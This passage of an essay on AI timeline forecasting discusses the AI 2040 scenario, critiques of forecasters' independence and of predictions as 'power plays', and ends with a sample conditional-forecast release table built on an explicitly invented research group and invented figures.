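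The title *AI 2040* still invites a misreading. *AI 2027* named the most likely year, and readers took it for a firm date. Someone who sees the two titles together may think the same people have moved their forecast back by 13 years, but *AI 2040* states that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) made the purpose clear by reporting that the proposal "calls for delaying" superintelligence to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's own blog, called the scenario a wish list.

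A recommendation this large also combines many assumptions into one condition. A commenter on the launch post objected that the story seems to need political leaders to have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and thought the US government was more likely to take over the AI companies. Someone with these doubts could accept every predicted effect of Plan A and still think the plan irrelevant. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare. He can do that without changing his forecasts of the technology, as the table of conditional forecasts showed.

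### Who checks the forecasters

A forecaster's description of her work does not guarantee that it is disinterested. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* accepts that Kokotajlo must have disagreed with OpenAI about something serious to leave over safety, but says he may still have taken most of his assumptions from the company. Neither Kokotajlo nor his readers could easily detect an influence like that.

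Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals build most of the influential models of AI timelines, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions. They recommend that rival teams rebuild the models, that "red teams" search for conditions in which the models fail, and that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They give the FrontierMath benchmark as one example of why independence matters. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day the company announced its new model's score.

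The labs hold the best evidence, so forecasters who stay independent of them have less to work with. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions to see any of that evidence. Checking also takes time that forecasters may think they don't have. Lifland and colleagues rushed out their November post because of "the urgency of the topic", warned that the modelling might contain errors, and asked readers to point them out. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of the institutions they propose would come too late.

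The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, arguing that predictions are often "power plays in disguise". She was writing in September 2026, days after the warnings that AI might kill everyone. She argues that a technology executive who calls his product the most important in history is selling it, and that if people believe him, they will buy it and make him right. In her view, most predictions contain veiled orders, and anyone who believes them uncritically is obeying in advance. She advises readers to ask who benefits from a prediction and what evidence supports it, and to refuse to let technology companies choose the questions.

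Véliz's argument is strongest against company leaders, who publish the earliest dates and raise money on them. But who benefits from a forecast doesn't show whether it is true, and these leaders have been too optimistic by only months. Her argument also applies in a broader sense to the AI Futures Project, which wants a pause and hopes to change what governments do. She also writes that predictions can fulfil themselves only if people believe them, but a lab that doubts a forecast may still hurry because it thinks its rivals believe it.

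She would rather describe a future she would like to live in, and what people would have to do to get there, than tell people what the future will probably look like. *AI 2040* does much the same, though she might reject its content, since she does not want to slow AI down unless what companies are building is toxic. A claim that certain actions will lead to a better future is still a conditional forecast, and readers can question it in the way she recommends.

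### A sample release

An honest conditional forecast avoids most of these problems if the forecaster states her conditions clearly and readers can check her forecast. In the example below, which uses an invented research group and the invented figures from earlier, the headline would be "55% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if companies carry on, 10% if they slow down together". Putting both numbers in the headline makes it hard for a newspaper to shorten it to just one.

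| Item | What the group publishes | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | SAR: a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three named outside experts will judge whether a company has reached it. | Readers who have different milestones in mind can disagree by decades, and the group should not mark its own work. |
| Range | Without a slowdown, a 10% chance by April 2027, 55% by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2034. | A median alone hides both the chance that preparations are already late and the chance of a long wait. |
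| Assumptions | A slowdown means that at least two of the three largest developers halve the computing power they spend on AI research, for three months or more, under a law or a public agreement. One company's delay does not count. We think a slowdown is 25% likely, which makes our overall figure 44%. | A vague condition would let the group excuse any miss. The separate figures show whether a later revision concerns politics or technology. |
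| Who may react, and how | Our 25% allows for reactions to this forecast, which we expect to be small. Officials may read it as a sign that a rival country is about to win. It is a forecast for the whole industry, and we know of no evidence that any developer is close to SAR in secret. | Forecasts do most to feed a race when readers take them as news about a particular rival, as with the missile gap. |
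| What would change the forecast | If independent evaluators find that AI is speeding up research by less than 1.2 times in March, we expect to lower the 55% to about 35%. If they find more than 2.5 times, we expect to raise it to about 75%. | Readers can then see a revision as a response to evidence, and rivals can tell what to measure. |
| Next update | 1 March 2027, whether or not our view has changed. | If a group publishes only when it has changed its mind, every update looks like an alarm or a retreat. |
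| Our interests | We have called for an industry-wide pause, which this forecast may help to bring about. Two of us own shares in an AI company. Donors who worry about AI risk pay our salaries. | Readers can correct for a bias if they know its direction. In this case the interests point in different directions. |

A group that announces the date of its next update is making a promise, so it should choose a date it can keep. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the next one, due in the second quarter, slipped to August. Lifland and colleagues said they had been busy finishing *AI 2040* and a post on regulation, and improving their model. A late update does little harm while few people are waiting for it. But if officials began to plan around the date, a delay could start rumours that the forecasters had found something alarming.

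The item about reactions has the least evidence. A survey of company staff and officials before and after the release would help, especially if it also asked which dates they think their rivals expect. If the answers hardly changed, the group could stop worrying about its influence on those readers and concentrate on accuracy. If respondents' own dates stayed the same but the dates they attributed to rivals moved earlier, the forecast would be strengthening the expectation that drives a race, and the group would have a reason to change how it presents the next one.
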